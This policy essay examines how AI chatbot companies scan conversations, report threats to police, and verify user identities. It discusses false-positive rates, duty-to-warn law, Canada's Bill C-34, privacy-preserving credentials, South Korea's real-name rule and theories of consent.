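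Users may want more reporting to the police after hearing about Tumbler Ridge and less after hearing about the diary. Polls that describe only one kind of case can sway answers in the same way. Neither case shows how often companies flag the wrong person.

### How many flags would be wrong

Mistakes are hard to avoid when screening chats for people planning attacks. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, 100 of whom are planning an attack. A detector that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags only one innocent user in 100,000 would still flag about 10,000 innocent people.

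Innocent users flagged: 1,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = about 10,000

Share of flags that are right: 90 ÷ (10,000 + 90) = about 0.9%

Fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct, even though the detector is extremely accurate. The example assumes that the company checks each user once. If it checked every week with the same error rate, it would make about 520,000 false flags a year. A less accurate detector that wrongly flagged 5% of innocent users would flag 50 million people in a single check.

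Human reviewers can remove most of the false flags, but they will also dismiss some real planners. The number they dismiss depends on how much evidence they require before they call the police. The figures in this table are invented too.

| What reviewers require | Innocent people referred | Planners referred | Planners missed | Share of referrals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no review) | 10,000 | 90 | 10 | 0.9% |
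| A serious concern | 1,000 | 80 | 20 | 7% |
| A credible threat | 100 | 60 | 40 | 38% |
| A credible and imminent threat | 10 | 30 | 70 | 75% |

Dropping the requirement of imminence doubles the number of planners referred to the police, from 30 to 60, but also refers 90 more innocent people. Many people would accept that if the police made a discreet phone call, but fewer would if armed officers came to the door. The ratio is much worse if the standard is lowered again, with 900 more innocent people referred to find 20 more planners. Real reviewers may do better or worse than these figures, but any who lower their standard will also refer more innocent people to find more planners.

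Review itself reduces privacy, because wherever the company sets its threshold for reporting, its employees have to read the conversations of about 10,000 innocent people. Errors are also likely to affect crime novelists and people in a mental health crisis disproportionately, since both groups write about violence more than most users do. Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, told BetaKit that police lack the expertise to evaluate much of this material, including messages from people with mental health problems. OpenAI warned that "overenforcement" could distress young people and their families.

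Companies publish too little data to place any of them in the table. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI made roughly one referral to the police for every six million weekly users, which suggests a high bar. To judge how accurate these referrals are, outsiders would also need to know how many conversations OpenAI's software flagged, how many its reviewers read, and what the police found when they followed up.

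### Looking at groups instead of individuals

Some monitoring can be done without staff reading individual conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) describes a system that looks for patterns across many chats. A model first extracts a few features from each conversation, such as what the user wanted to do. Software then groups similar conversations. A second model writes a title and summary for each group and is told to leave out private details. The system discards any group that comes from too few people. Staff see a description such as "requests for help with tax forms" and the size of the group, but not the messages in it.

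Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts that were producing spam to manipulate search engines. No single conversation looked suspicious, but the accounts used prompts with a similar structure. The system can also find kinds of misuse that nobody has built a detector for yet, and show where existing detectors raise false alarms.

Summarizing conversations in groups is a poor way to stop a lone attacker. The minimum group size that protects individuals' privacy also hides a plan that only one person is discussing. In the example above, the 100 planners might be hidden in a much larger group of people writing thrillers. A summary of last month's conversations also comes too late to act on a threat about tonight.

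Clio is still dragnet surveillance, because a machine has to process every conversation in the sample. It reduces human access to those conversations, but only as far as the company restrains itself, since Anthropic had to trace the spam back to particular accounts to remove those accounts. Clio is therefore useful for studying how people misuse a model, and it could supply statistics to a regulator, but someone still has to decide whether to report a particular person.

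### The case for a duty to warn

For decades, therapists have had to decide whether to report what a patient tells them. In 1969 a student at the University of California told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, readily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained the student and released him. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the student killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

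The argument for extending this duty to chatbot companies starts with the victim, who has no other way to learn of the danger. Confidentiality matters at least as much in therapy as in a chat with a commercial product, yet therapists can be required to break it when someone's life is at risk. Once an employee has read the message, the company loses little by making a phone call. Without a legal duty, a private firm decides how much danger strangers must bear, and it has commercial reasons to avoid both scandals and a reputation for informing on its customers. A statute would at least leave that decision to a legislature. British Columbia has asked for something similar, which its attorney general, Niki Sharma, calls a "clear national reporting threshold" for credible threats (Government of British Columbia, 2026).

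The analogy with therapists is weakest on how much each side knows about the person. A therapist knows the patient, is trained to judge risk and sees perhaps a few dozen people, while a reviewer at an AI company reads the text of a stranger whom software has picked out from a billion people. The *Tarasoff* duty also covers what a therapist should have known. Applied to a chatbot company, that standard could require it to search every conversation, and the fear of lawsuits would push it towards reporting anything doubtful. The company would then move up a row or two in the table.

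A narrower law could require a report only after a human reviewer had concluded that a threat was serious. Like the US law on reporting images of child abuse, it would not order anyone to search, which would make it less open to challenge under the Fourth Amendment. But a company could avoid the duty to report by reviewing less.

Even a narrow duty to report would have made no difference in Tumbler Ridge if it had copied OpenAI's standard, because the reviewers had decided that the standard was not met. Canadian law treats imminence more flexibly. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada allowed a psychiatrist to disclose a man's plan to kill despite lawyer-client confidentiality. The court asked whether there was a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, whether the harm would be death or serious injury, and whether the danger was imminent. To be imminent, the danger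 had to create a sense of urgency, but the harm could be some time away. A plan to attack a school in eight months might pass that test if the messages were specific enough.

Therapists' experience with duties to warn gives some reason for caution. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, compared American states with and without mandatory duties and estimated that the duties increased homicides by about 5%. Patients may have stopped confiding, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. This is only one study of state laws, and chatbot users may react differently, but it shows that a duty to warn could cause deaths as well as prevent them. A call to the police also sometimes fails to prevent a killing, as it did in *Tarasoff*.

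### Michael Geist's case for transparency

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, opposes a wider duty to report. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, a newspaper column published soon after the shooting, he argued that low thresholds for reporting could expose innocent users to police investigations "or worse" and would encourage companies to watch their users more closely. He also saw no natural limit to such a duty, because almost everything people write now passes through a technology company. A rule for chatbots would presumably extend to emails, text messages and documents stored online.

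Geist thought OpenAI should be judged by whether it had a sound process and followed it. He told BetaKit that, from what he had heard, the company's approach "sounds quite reasonable". But he was troubled that a minister had to summon executives to learn what the process was. He therefore wanted the law to make companies publish their standards for escalating a case and yearly totals of their disclosures to the police. If the standards proved too strict, the government could then develop uniform ones.

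One objection to his comparison with email is that an email usually has a human recipient who can raise the alarm. When someone confides a plan to a chatbot, the company's reviewer may be the only other person who learns of it, so a rule for chatbots need not extend to email. But the lack of a human recipient can also be an argument against review, because writing that no other person was meant to read is close to a diary, and few people would want notebook makers to inspect diaries.

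Transparency also has limits. If OpenAI had published its criteria, Canadians would have known in 2025 that it did not report threats it considered remote, and they might have objected in time. But a careful attacker can learn from published criteria what to avoid, and a yearly total does not show how many reports were mistaken. The main advantage of transparency is that it is easier to reverse than mandatory reporting. A country can start with disclosure and add a duty to report later, with better evidence, but it cannot undo the police visits to people's homes that mandatory reporting has already caused.

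### Canada's bill

The Canadian government largely followed Geist's advice. On June 10, 2026 it introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which contains no duty to report users to the police. *Everything All At Once* (Geist, 2026) explains that the bill would require companies to disclose "the criteria and processes, if any" by which they decide whether to notify the police of content suggesting a risk of death or serious injury. They would also have to publish the number of notifications and the circumstances. A five-year review would recommend whether to make reporting compulsory.

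Earlier experience may have made the government cautious. Geist (2026) recalled in March that a previous online harms proposal had drawn widespread criticism for encouraging platforms to monitor users and report them rapidly to law enforcement. The government had to start again and added privacy safeguards to the next version.

If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to kill or seriously injure another person, C-34 would instead require the chatbot to interrupt the conversation at once and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. The company would still have to scan messages, but no employee or police officer would need to read them. A false alarm would also do much less harm. In the invented example, 10,000 innocent people would see an unwanted offer of help. But a determined attacker can ignore the offer.

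The bill excludes private messaging features, according to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026), so it treats talking to a chatbot differently from talking to a friend. Companies that break its rules could face administrative penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

British Columbia welcomed the online safety bill but objected that it included no duty to report, according to Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). In September, after the *Mother Jones* article, Attorney General Niki Sharma also asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

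The province could still get some kind of national threshold. GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms* reports that the bill would create a Digital Safety Commission, which could issue guidance on when companies should contact law enforcement. If it did, appointed commissioners would make the most sensitive decision about police reporting, and Parliament would not have voted on the threshold.

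Parliament has so far concentrated on other parts of the bill. A House of Commons committee began hearings in November, and most of the argument has been about banning children under 16 from social media and about the definition of hate speech, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Even Geist focused his opening remarks to the committee on the ban, online hate and the many questions left to later regulations (Geist, *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, 2026).

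By December 5 the committee had one day of testimony left, and amendments were to follow in the new year. The government has a majority and can pass the bill in whatever form it chooses. It would then have to set up the commission. Geist (2026) reports in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* that an opposition member, citing the government's own estimates, said the commission would need 12 to 18 months or more before it could make rules. Until the new duties take effect, OpenAI and Anthropic will keep applying their own standards to Canadian users.

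## Identity checks on users

A flagged conversation leads to an account, which may be linked to little more than an email address and a payment card. An identity check links the account to the user's passport and face. OpenAI and Anthropic now ask some users to complete one, for several reasons, some of which have little to do with AI safety.

### How a check works and who keeps the data

The user photographs a passport, driving licence or national identity card. Software reads the name and date of birth and looks for signs of tampering. The user then takes a live selfie, so that a thief can't hold up a stolen photo instead. Wallstreetcn's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？* describes a ChatGPT prompt for a short video in which the user turns their head and blinks. The software converts the faces in the selfie and the document into two lists of numbers, called face templates, and accepts the user if the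 lists are similar enough. Requiring a closer match keeps out more impostors but also rejects more honest people with old photos.

Anthropic and OpenAI both use an outside firm, Persona, to verify people. The table compares who keeps what, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* and OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*.

| | Anthropic's identity check | OpenAI's age check |
|---|---|---|
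| Persona keeps | The document images and selfie, for as long as Anthropic decides | The document images and selfie, for up to seven days |
| The AI company gets | The result, and access to Persona's records when needed, for example to review an appeal | A date of birth or an estimated age |

OpenAI lets people cover the ID number before they photograph their document. Anthropic's privacy policy lists ID numbers and face templates among the data the company may collect, according to Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*. A leaked face template is more dangerous than a leaked password because its owner cannot change it.

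### From developers to ordinary users

OpenAI's identity checks began with developers. In April 2025, it started requiring a government ID from organisations that wanted to build on its most advanced models, and said this was to reduce unsafe use (Singh, 2025, *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models*). By October 2026, the requirement had expanded to cover "certain products, features, models, or programs", and each person could verify only one account or organisation (OpenAI, *API Organization Verification*).

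Checks were next extended to ordinary users in January 2026, when OpenAI introduced software that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) named four kinds of evidence: the age of the account, the times of day when it is active, patterns of use and the age the user gave. If the estimate is uncertain, the account gets the version of ChatGPT for teenagers, which limits sexual and violent role play, among other things. By November the software was also using the general topics of a user's conversations.

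If OpenAI's software mistakes an adult for a teenager, the adult can prove their age to another company, Persona, with a selfie, an ID or both, depending on the country. If the software misjudged one adult in fifty, 20 million out of a billion adults would have to choose between this check and the teenagers' version. OpenAI stops predicting a person's age once they have verified it, so some adults can avoid this analysis of their behaviour, but only by showing Persona their face or ID.

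Anthropic added limited identity checks to Claude in April 2026. On June 8 it published a new privacy policy with a section on verification (PPC Land, *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts*, 2026). The policy took effect on July 8 and applies only to consumer accounts (Anthropic, *Updates to our Privacy Policy*). By August Anthropic was also checking some businesses, whose representatives must supply a registration number and their own ID, much as in the KYC schemes for buyers of compute.

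Legislatures have also begun to require checks. New Californian laws extend age checks to AI chatbots, according to *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots* (McConvey, 2026). Because a legislature requires them, these checks have a collective authorisation that a company's own policy lacks.

### What Anthropic said and what users objected to

In June, Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman said the checks applied to a small subset of users, whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned. The checks were meant to let these users appeal instead of losing their accounts outright, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). By this reasoning, the check helps flagged users, who would otherwise have no way to respond to the company's suspicion.

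Anthropic's help page allows much broader checks. A user may have to verify when "accessing certain capabilities" or as part of "routine platform integrity checks", neither of which requires any suspicion. Aciman may have described the practice accurately, but users who accept checks on a few flagged accounts haven't accepted routine checks on everyone. The policy also refers to users who "choose" to verify, but that choice is a weak form of consent when the user would otherwise lose an account they rely on.

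Many complaints concerned Persona, whose investors include Founders Fund, which Peter Thiel co-founded and which has also invested in Anthropic. When users of the chat service Discord also objected to Persona's link to Thiel, its chief operating officer, Christie Kim, answered that Thiel had no seat on its board and no role in its operations. Biometric Update also quoted a summary of a Reddit thread in which users overwhelmingly called Anthropic's policy a betrayal of trust. The summary is poor evidence of what most customers thought, because an AI wrote it and people who join such a thread are hardly typical users.

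Kim's answer does not address the risk of a leak. In 2025, a developer objecting to OpenAI's checks in the forum thread *OpenAI Non-Announcement* worried about what would happen to biometric data if a partner firm went bankrupt or was hacked. In October 2025, Discord disclosed that hackers had reached a contractor's systems and might have seen the ID photos of about 70,000 users, who had sent them in to appeal decisions about their age. Anthropic offers an appeal process as the benefit of its own check.

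In November 2026 Anthropic was accused of collecting photos and face geometry without properly telling users how long it would store them, according to Sostav.ru's *Claude обвинили в незаконном сборе биометрических данных пользователей* (2026). Anthropic's help page says the company decides how long to keep the data, but gives no number of days. It is easier to hold OpenAI to its seven-day limit for age checks.

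People can also pass the check and still be refused. One developer complained in *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI* that the scanner had accepted a driving licence but OpenAI had denied access, with no explanation and no second attempt. Another got stuck because of a mismatch in the document's language, and support staff replied in *Requesting Staff Assistance* that they could not reset the check. These are only two complaints, and OpenAI now offers retries or appeals in some cases, but it still tells users that nobody can manually override a result or give more details about a decision. Anthropic allows several attempts and has a form for people who fail them all.

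### Four aims for one check

Companies and governments can use the same passport scan for very different purposes. An older version of Anthropic's help page listed the reasons an account might be banned after verification, including breaking the usage policy, being under 18 and signing up from an unsupported country. The following table lists what a company would need to know for each purpose.

| Aim | What the company needs to know | Does it need a name? |
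|---|---|---|
| Protecting children | Whether the user is an adult | No |
| Preventing misuse | Whether a banned user has come back | No, unless it wants to report the user |
| Export control | The user's nationality or location | No |
| Stopping the copying of models | Whether one person is behind many accounts | No |

Preventing misuse is the reason for identity checks that most clearly counts as AI safety. Anthropic's two strongest models of June 2026, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, were the same underlying system. Anthropic offered Fable, which had strong safeguards, to everyone, and Mythos, which had fewer, only to a small group of trusted partners who needed it to defend software against hackers. It could not have restricted access this way without knowing who its customers were. The case for checking everyone is weaker. A passport does not reveal what its owner intends, so a first-time attacker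 would pass, and an attacker who expected to fail could use a stolen ID or a different company's model.

Protecting children is a worthy aim, but it differs from that of most AI safety monitoring, which addresses harm that users may do to others. Like age limits on films and alcohol, child protection addresses harm that the product may do to its user.

Copying usually means distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Wallstreetcn interprets OpenAI's limit of one organisation per ID as partly a defence against this, although OpenAI's stated reason was unsafe use. Distillation can matter for safety because the copy may lack the original's safeguards, but it also takes customers from the original developer. A company that presents a defence of its market as a safety measure asks for more trust than it deserves.

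Export control also has more than one aim. Keeping a dangerous model away from a hostile army would make people safer, but restricting access by nationality is a crude way to do it, because it treats a nurse in Portugal and a foreign intelligence officer alike.

### The American order of June 2026

The United States briefly imposed such a rule. On June 12 the government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order came from the Commerce Department, according to a US official cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). It also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it shut both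 models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic had improved its safeguards (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

Some observers connected the order with the new privacy policy. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* (2026) suggested that Anthropic might want identity checks so it could make the blocked models available again. This is less likely because Anthropic published the policy four days before the order arrived. It had been working closely with the government for weeks and might have expected something like it, but its account gives no sign of that. When Anthropic announced the models' return, it promised the government early access to new models, faster information sharing and joint research, but did not mention identity checks. Fable also came back for users worldwide, which made a nationality check unnecessary.

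Anthropic still says the checks are meant to prevent abuse, enforce its policies and comply with the law. Lawyers noticed that "comply with the law" could cover a future order. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers to evaluate whether they need internal controls on users' nationality.

If companies build such controls, they could respond to the next order by using passports on file to cut off only foreigners, who have no vote in the United States. In June, Americans lost access along with everyone else, which gave American voters and businesses a reason to object. Users who verified their age or appealed against a flag in July would have supplied the data for a cutoff by nationality.

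### Proving one fact without giving a name

None of the four aims in the table necessarily requires a name, so in principle users could prove only the one relevant fact about themselves. In the 1980s, the cryptographer David Chaum devised a way to do this, called a blind signature. It lets an issuer vouch for someone without being able to track what they do afterwards.

A example with small numbers shows how the signature works. Suppose a passport office has a secret key that it uses only to sign numbers for adults. To sign a number, the office raises it to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder. Anyone can check the signature by cubing it and dividing by 33. The remainder should be the original number.

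1. The user picks a number, 4, and disguises it by multiplying it by 2³. The result is 32.
2. The office checks the user's passport and signs the disguised number. 32⁷ divided by 33 leaves 32.
3. The user removes the disguise by dividing by 2, which gives 16.
4. The user shows 4 and 16 to the chatbot company. 16³ is 4,096, which leaves 4 when divided by 33, so the signature is genuine.

The office has seen only 32, and the company only 4 and 16. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long and a random disguise, so the office and the company could not identify the user even by comparing their records.

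Privacy-preserving credentials can also show that someone is a real person. In *Personhood Credentials* (2024), Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed that an issuer give each person at most one credential, which would produce a different pseudonym for every website. A company could then permanently ban a pseudonym, or stop one person from opening a thousand accounts, without learning anyone's identity.

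An adult can obtain one of these credentials and lend it to a 15-year-old, and nobody can trace it back to the lender. Tying the credential to a locked phone makes lending harder but excludes people without a suitable phone. Somebody still has to inspect the documents, so a sensitive database may move from the AI company's contractor to the issuer. Users can also reveal who they are by paying with a card or typing their name into the chat. If a user threatens to kill someone, the company cannot tell the police who it is. Whether that is a flaw depends on how much one wants chatbot companies to report people.

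More surprisingly, Anthropic and OpenAI both reject digital IDs for identity verification and insist on the physical card, even though many digital driving licences can confirm that the holder is over 18 and reveal nothing else. The reason may be that a photo of a phone screen is easy to fake, but the companies could instead read the licence's digital signature, which is very hard to forge. By the end of 2026, EU countries are due to offer their citizens digital wallets that can share single facts, so the companies will soon have less excuse for collecting whole documents.

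### South Korea's real-name rule

South Korea has already tried linking what people write online to their legal identity. From July 2007, to reduce abuse, it required large websites to verify users before letting them comment, usually with the resident registration number that the state assigns to every citizen. Users could still post under a nickname, but the police could find out who they were. In 2009, after the suicide of the actress Choi Jin-sil, who had been the target of online rumours, the government extended the rule to many more sites by lowering the threshold from 300,000 daily visitors to 100,000.

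The effects were small. According to the Korea Communications Commission, which regulated the internet, 13.9% of comments were malicious in 2007, and that share fell by only 0.9 percentage points the following year. Daegon Cho and Alessandro Acquisti of Carnegie Mellon University found a larger effect, with swearing and similar behaviour falling by as much as 30% overall. The drop came mainly from people who commented once or twice, while the most frequent commenters hardly changed. If chatbot users react in the same way, identity checks will restrain occasional users more than determined ones.

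Some users and companies also avoided the rule. In 2009 Google turned off comments and uploads on the Korean version of YouTube instead of verifying users' identities, and Koreans could still post by changing their country setting.

In July 2011 hackers stole the data of about 35 million users of the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld in South Korea, a country of about 50 million people. The data included names, phone numbers and resident registration numbers. Korean websites held such data partly because the real-name rule had required them to collect it. The damage outlasted the rule, because Koreans could not change a leaked resident number until 2017.

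The Constitutional Court unanimously struck the rule down in August 2012. It accepted that the aim was legitimate but found the restriction on free speech disproportionate. The state had not shown that illegal posts had fallen significantly, and it had less restrictive options, such as tracing offenders through their internet addresses, removing posts and awarding damages to victims. The rule treated every user as a potential criminal, discouraged lawful criticism and exposed people to data leaks. The court also noted that it disadvantaged foreigners without a resident number.

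Unlike a malicious comment, which hurts its target in public, a chatbot conversation is private until someone acts on it. Help with a cyberattack is also much more serious than an insult, so preventing it could justify a stronger measure. But the court's questions about evidence and gentler options also apply to chatbots, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published figures on how much misuse its identity checks prevent. Koreans could also take their complaint to a constitutional court because a law had imposed the rule, an option users generally lack when a company sets its own rule.

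### People without documents and people who need anonymity

The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity. Many others have a document that OpenAI or Anthropic would reject, such as an expired passport or the temporary paper licence that some American states issue. Refugees, homeless people and people whose appearance no longer matches their photo are more likely to fail an identity check.

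How much failing an identity check matters depends on what the person loses. An adult who cannot prove their age to OpenAI can usually keep using ChatGPT with the restrictions for teenagers, and a developer who fails verification keeps any existing access. But if companies put their best models behind an ID check, people without papers, including those who might want help applying for them, will have to use weaker models.

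Other people have identity documents but good reasons not to show them. A nurse who suspects her hospital of fraud, for example, might ask a chatbot how to report it. If her account is unverified, someone who obtained the log would have to work out who wrote it, which they might do from her email address, her payment card or the details of her story. If she has passed an identity check, the account is also linked to a copy of her passport. Anthropic promises not to share this data for marketing or other unrelated purposes, but it will disclose it in response to valid legal process. A dissident, or a gay man in a country that punishes homosexuality, may be hiding from the same authorities who can start that process.

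## What could justify monitoring people who have not agreed to it

Many people dislike having their chats scanned or their passports copied but use AI models anyway. A company or government that monitors them could claim that users agreed to it when they signed up, that their political community decided on it, or that the danger is too great for their objections to count. Each claim could hold without the others, so a law might justify monitoring that no user had truly agreed to.

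### Terms of service as consent

The usual conditions of valid consent come from medicine. Doctors once decided how to treat their patients and how much to tell them. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, describe how medical ethics came to require that patients understand what they agree to, choose freely and have the capacity to decide. European data protection law adds that people must be able to withdraw their consent at any time. A free choice also requires a real alternative, which the employee whose firm permitted only one chatbot did not have.

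Most users know little about what they are accepting. In June 2026 the search company DuckDuckGo asked 1,944 American adults about six facts on how companies store, review and disclose chats, including that employees may read them. According to DuckDuckGo's *Survey*, 43% knew none of the six, and only 25% knew that courts and the police can subpoena chats. DuckDuckGo has a commercial interest in such results because, as CyberInsider noted, it runs a chatbot service that it promotes as more private than its rivals. It also chose the six facts, and its unweighted online sample included people who never use chatbots. But about a third of self-described active users also knew none of the facts. A company could presume that a typical user knows them only if the true figures were very different.

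Reading the terms is a lot to ask of users. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) describes a study of six American AI companies' privacy policies in which researchers had to work through 28 long documents.

A short notice is easier to read, and Canadian regulators have examined whether one is enough. In May 2026 the federal privacy commissioner and the privacy authorities of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta published findings on how OpenAI had used chats to train the models behind early versions of ChatGPT. The case concerned training, not safety monitoring, but OpenAI relies on the same sign-up process for both. The company argued that users gave implied consent by typing messages after a notice had warned them that chats "may be reviewed and used to train our models". The notice appeared only once, when someone created an account. People without an account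 saw it after they had sent their first message.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) explains why three of the four authorities rejected OpenAI's argument. They found that OpenAI should have asked for express consent because chats can contain sensitive information and many users had not realised that human trainers might read theirs. Quebec's commission, which applied a different law, found the notice adequate for account holders but not for people using the free web version. It also held that training should have been off by default.

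OpenAI told the regulators that by October 2023 a negligible number of Canadian users had opted out of training. The regulators did not treat this as approval. People who didn't know about the training had no reason to opt out, and until April 2024 anyone who did so through the settings lost their chat history. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada called this a "deceptive design pattern". A company that cites a lack of complaints about its safety monitoring should likewise have to explain what users knew and what they would have lost by refusing.

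The federal commissioner nevertheless accepted that OpenAI could rely on implied consent for future models, because of a better filter for personal details and because more people now use AI and are likely to understand roughly how companies train it. British Columbia and Alberta made no such finding. Under the federal reasoning, a company can begin a practice without valid consent and acquire consent later, once the public has got used to it. The public may also know less than the commissioner assumed. A month after the decision, 53% of the Americans in DuckDuckGo's poll did not know, or were not sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default.

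Changing to another chatbot offers little escape. All six companies in the Stanford study trained on chats by default, and OpenAI and Anthropic both scan for threats. Someone with a powerful computer and some skill can instead run an open-weight model at home, where no company sees the conversation. (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and some developers publish them.)

Basing safety monitoring on consent creates a contradiction. Consent is valid only if people can refuse, and a person planning an attack has the strongest reason to refuse. A scheme that let people opt out easily would therefore mostly record harmless people. Collecting data for advertising or model training does not have this problem, because it still works if some people opt out.

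Withdrawal is also incomplete. Closing an account stops future logging, but flagged chats can stay on a company's servers for years. Pistilli and Trevelin point out that personal data leaves traces in any model trained on it, and that these are very hard to remove. The brother-in-law in the earlier example never agreed to anything, so he has no consent to withdraw.

Terms of service give users fair warning and give both users and regulators something to hold the company to. But they are too weak to justify a power to read people's conversations and report them to the police.

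### Locke's highway and Simmons's boardroom

Governments cannot show that every citizen expressly consented to their rule, so their defenders have often relied on tacit consent. Locke thought that anyone who uses any part of a government's territory tacitly agrees to obey its laws, even someone "barely travelling freely on the highway". On this view, a resident of a country with a law on chat monitoring has consented to that law by living there.

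A. John Simmons, in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), accepted that silence can be consent. He imagined a company chairman who tells the board that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and asks if anyone objects. Nobody speaks. Their silence counts as consent because they know the chairman is asking for it, they have a definite time to object, and objecting is easy and will not ruin them.

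Living in a country meets none of these conditions. Nobody asks residents whether they object, they have no deadline for objecting, and they can refuse only by emigrating. David Hume made a similar point in 1748, comparing such a resident to a man carried onto a ship in his sleep, who supposedly consents to the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea. OpenAI's early notice also does poorly by Simmons's conditions. It did not invite objections, and users who later found the opt-out had to give up their chat history.

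Simmons concluded that very few people have consented to their government. Opponents of monitoring should be careful about relying on this, because it counts equally against taxes, speed limits and privacy laws. Simmons did not think that people may ignore every law. A murderer does wrong whether or not he consented to the criminal code, and other people may stop him. It is harder to say what they may do to the vast majority of people, who are not planning to hurt anyone.

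### What a vote, an assembly or public reasons can add

If individual consent is unavailable, a fair collective decision may be the next best thing. Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, has defended majority voting, arguing that it gives equal weight to each person's view when people disagree but need a common rule. AI monitoring sometimes requires a common rule because a person who refuses to be monitored cannot bear all the risk alone, since an attack might also kill their neighbours.

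A statute also makes monitoring easier to control. Voters can see which legislators supported it and vote them out, and a later parliament can repeal it. An expiry date would force legislators to defend the measure again after the original scare had passed. A vague statute weakens these advantages. A law that told companies to take "reasonable steps" against misuse would let the companies, rather than legislators, decide whose conversations to read.

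A citizens' assembly addresses a different weakness, which is that most voters know very little about the subject. The organisers randomly choose ordinary people who roughly reflect the population, and give them time to question experts and debate the issue. In Ireland, 99 citizens and a judge spent five weekends on abortion in 2016 and 2017 and recommended a more liberal law. About 66% of voters then approved the constitutional change in a referendum.

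The referendum was essential, because nobody had elected the 99. Cristina Lafont, a political philosopher, objects to giving assemblies the final decision because everyone else would have to defer blindly to people they did not choose and cannot remove. Unlike DuckDuckGo's poll, an assembly on chat monitoring could show what the public might think if it understood how the system worked. But the rest of the public might not accept the result, since they would not have spent five weekends on the question.

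Philosophers influenced by Rawls think that majority support is not enough, and that those who exercise political power must also give citizens reasons that people with different values could reasonably accept. Preventing mass murder is such a reason, but stopping a competitor from copying a model is a much weaker reason to make a user hand over a passport. The requirement also limits secrecy. A government could hide the exact phrases that trigger a flag, because attackers who knew them would avoid them, but it would have to disclose what kinds of harm it looks for, who reads the messages and what happens to people flagged by mistake.

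A strict version of public justification gives every reasonable citizen a veto, so a committed defender of private correspondence might block any scanning. A lenient version requires only that the reasons be of a suitable kind, and nearly any security measure passes that test. Public justification is therefore better for ruling out bad arguments for monitoring than for deciding how much monitoring to allow.

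### Outvoted minorities and foreigners

A majority can vote for monitoring because they expect it to mainly affect other people. In a 2003 article on security and liberty, Waldron warned that talk of balancing the two hides who gives up liberty and who gets security. If a law lowers the threshold for reporting threats, most voters will never notice, but people who write crime fiction or are going through a mental health crisis will get more visits from the police.

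When a majority approves monitoring, the state still has obligations to the people who were outvoted. It should avoid placing the burden of monitoring on a group because that group is unpopular. If the software makes more mistakes about some people than others, the state should measure and reduce the difference. Anyone flagged should be able to find out, challenge the decision and obtain compensation for a serious error. The people who were outvoted also need a realistic chance to reopen the question, which requires the state to publish how well the monitoring works.

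Foreigners have a stronger complaint than outvoted citizens, because they had no vote at all. Most of ChatGPT's users live outside the United States, yet American law and companies largely determine what happens to their messages. The political theorist Arash Abizadeh has argued that a state must justify its border controls to the outsiders it coerces as well as to its own citizens. By similar reasoning, Congress could not justify scanning a Canadian's chats merely by showing that Americans wanted it.

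Foreign users could get some protection from their own countries' institutions. The Canadian investigation gave people who cannot vote in California a public account of what OpenAI had done, and during it the company stopped making users choose between privacy and their chat history. But OpenAI refused to let the investigators inspect its systems, so they had to rely on what the company told them for much of their evidence. A foreign regulator with more power would help, as would an agreement between countries to treat each other's citizens no worse than their own.

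### Bostrom's argument from catastrophe

A large enough danger might justify monitoring people without their agreement. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He asks readers to imagine that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. This turned out to be physically impossible, but nobody knew that in advance.

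His case for surveillance has three premises:

1. Some technology may one day let individuals or small groups cause mass death with materials that are easy to get.
2. Only pervasive monitoring could reliably stop them.
3. The devastation would be bad enough to outweigh the risk that someone abuses the monitoring.

Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in global economic output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

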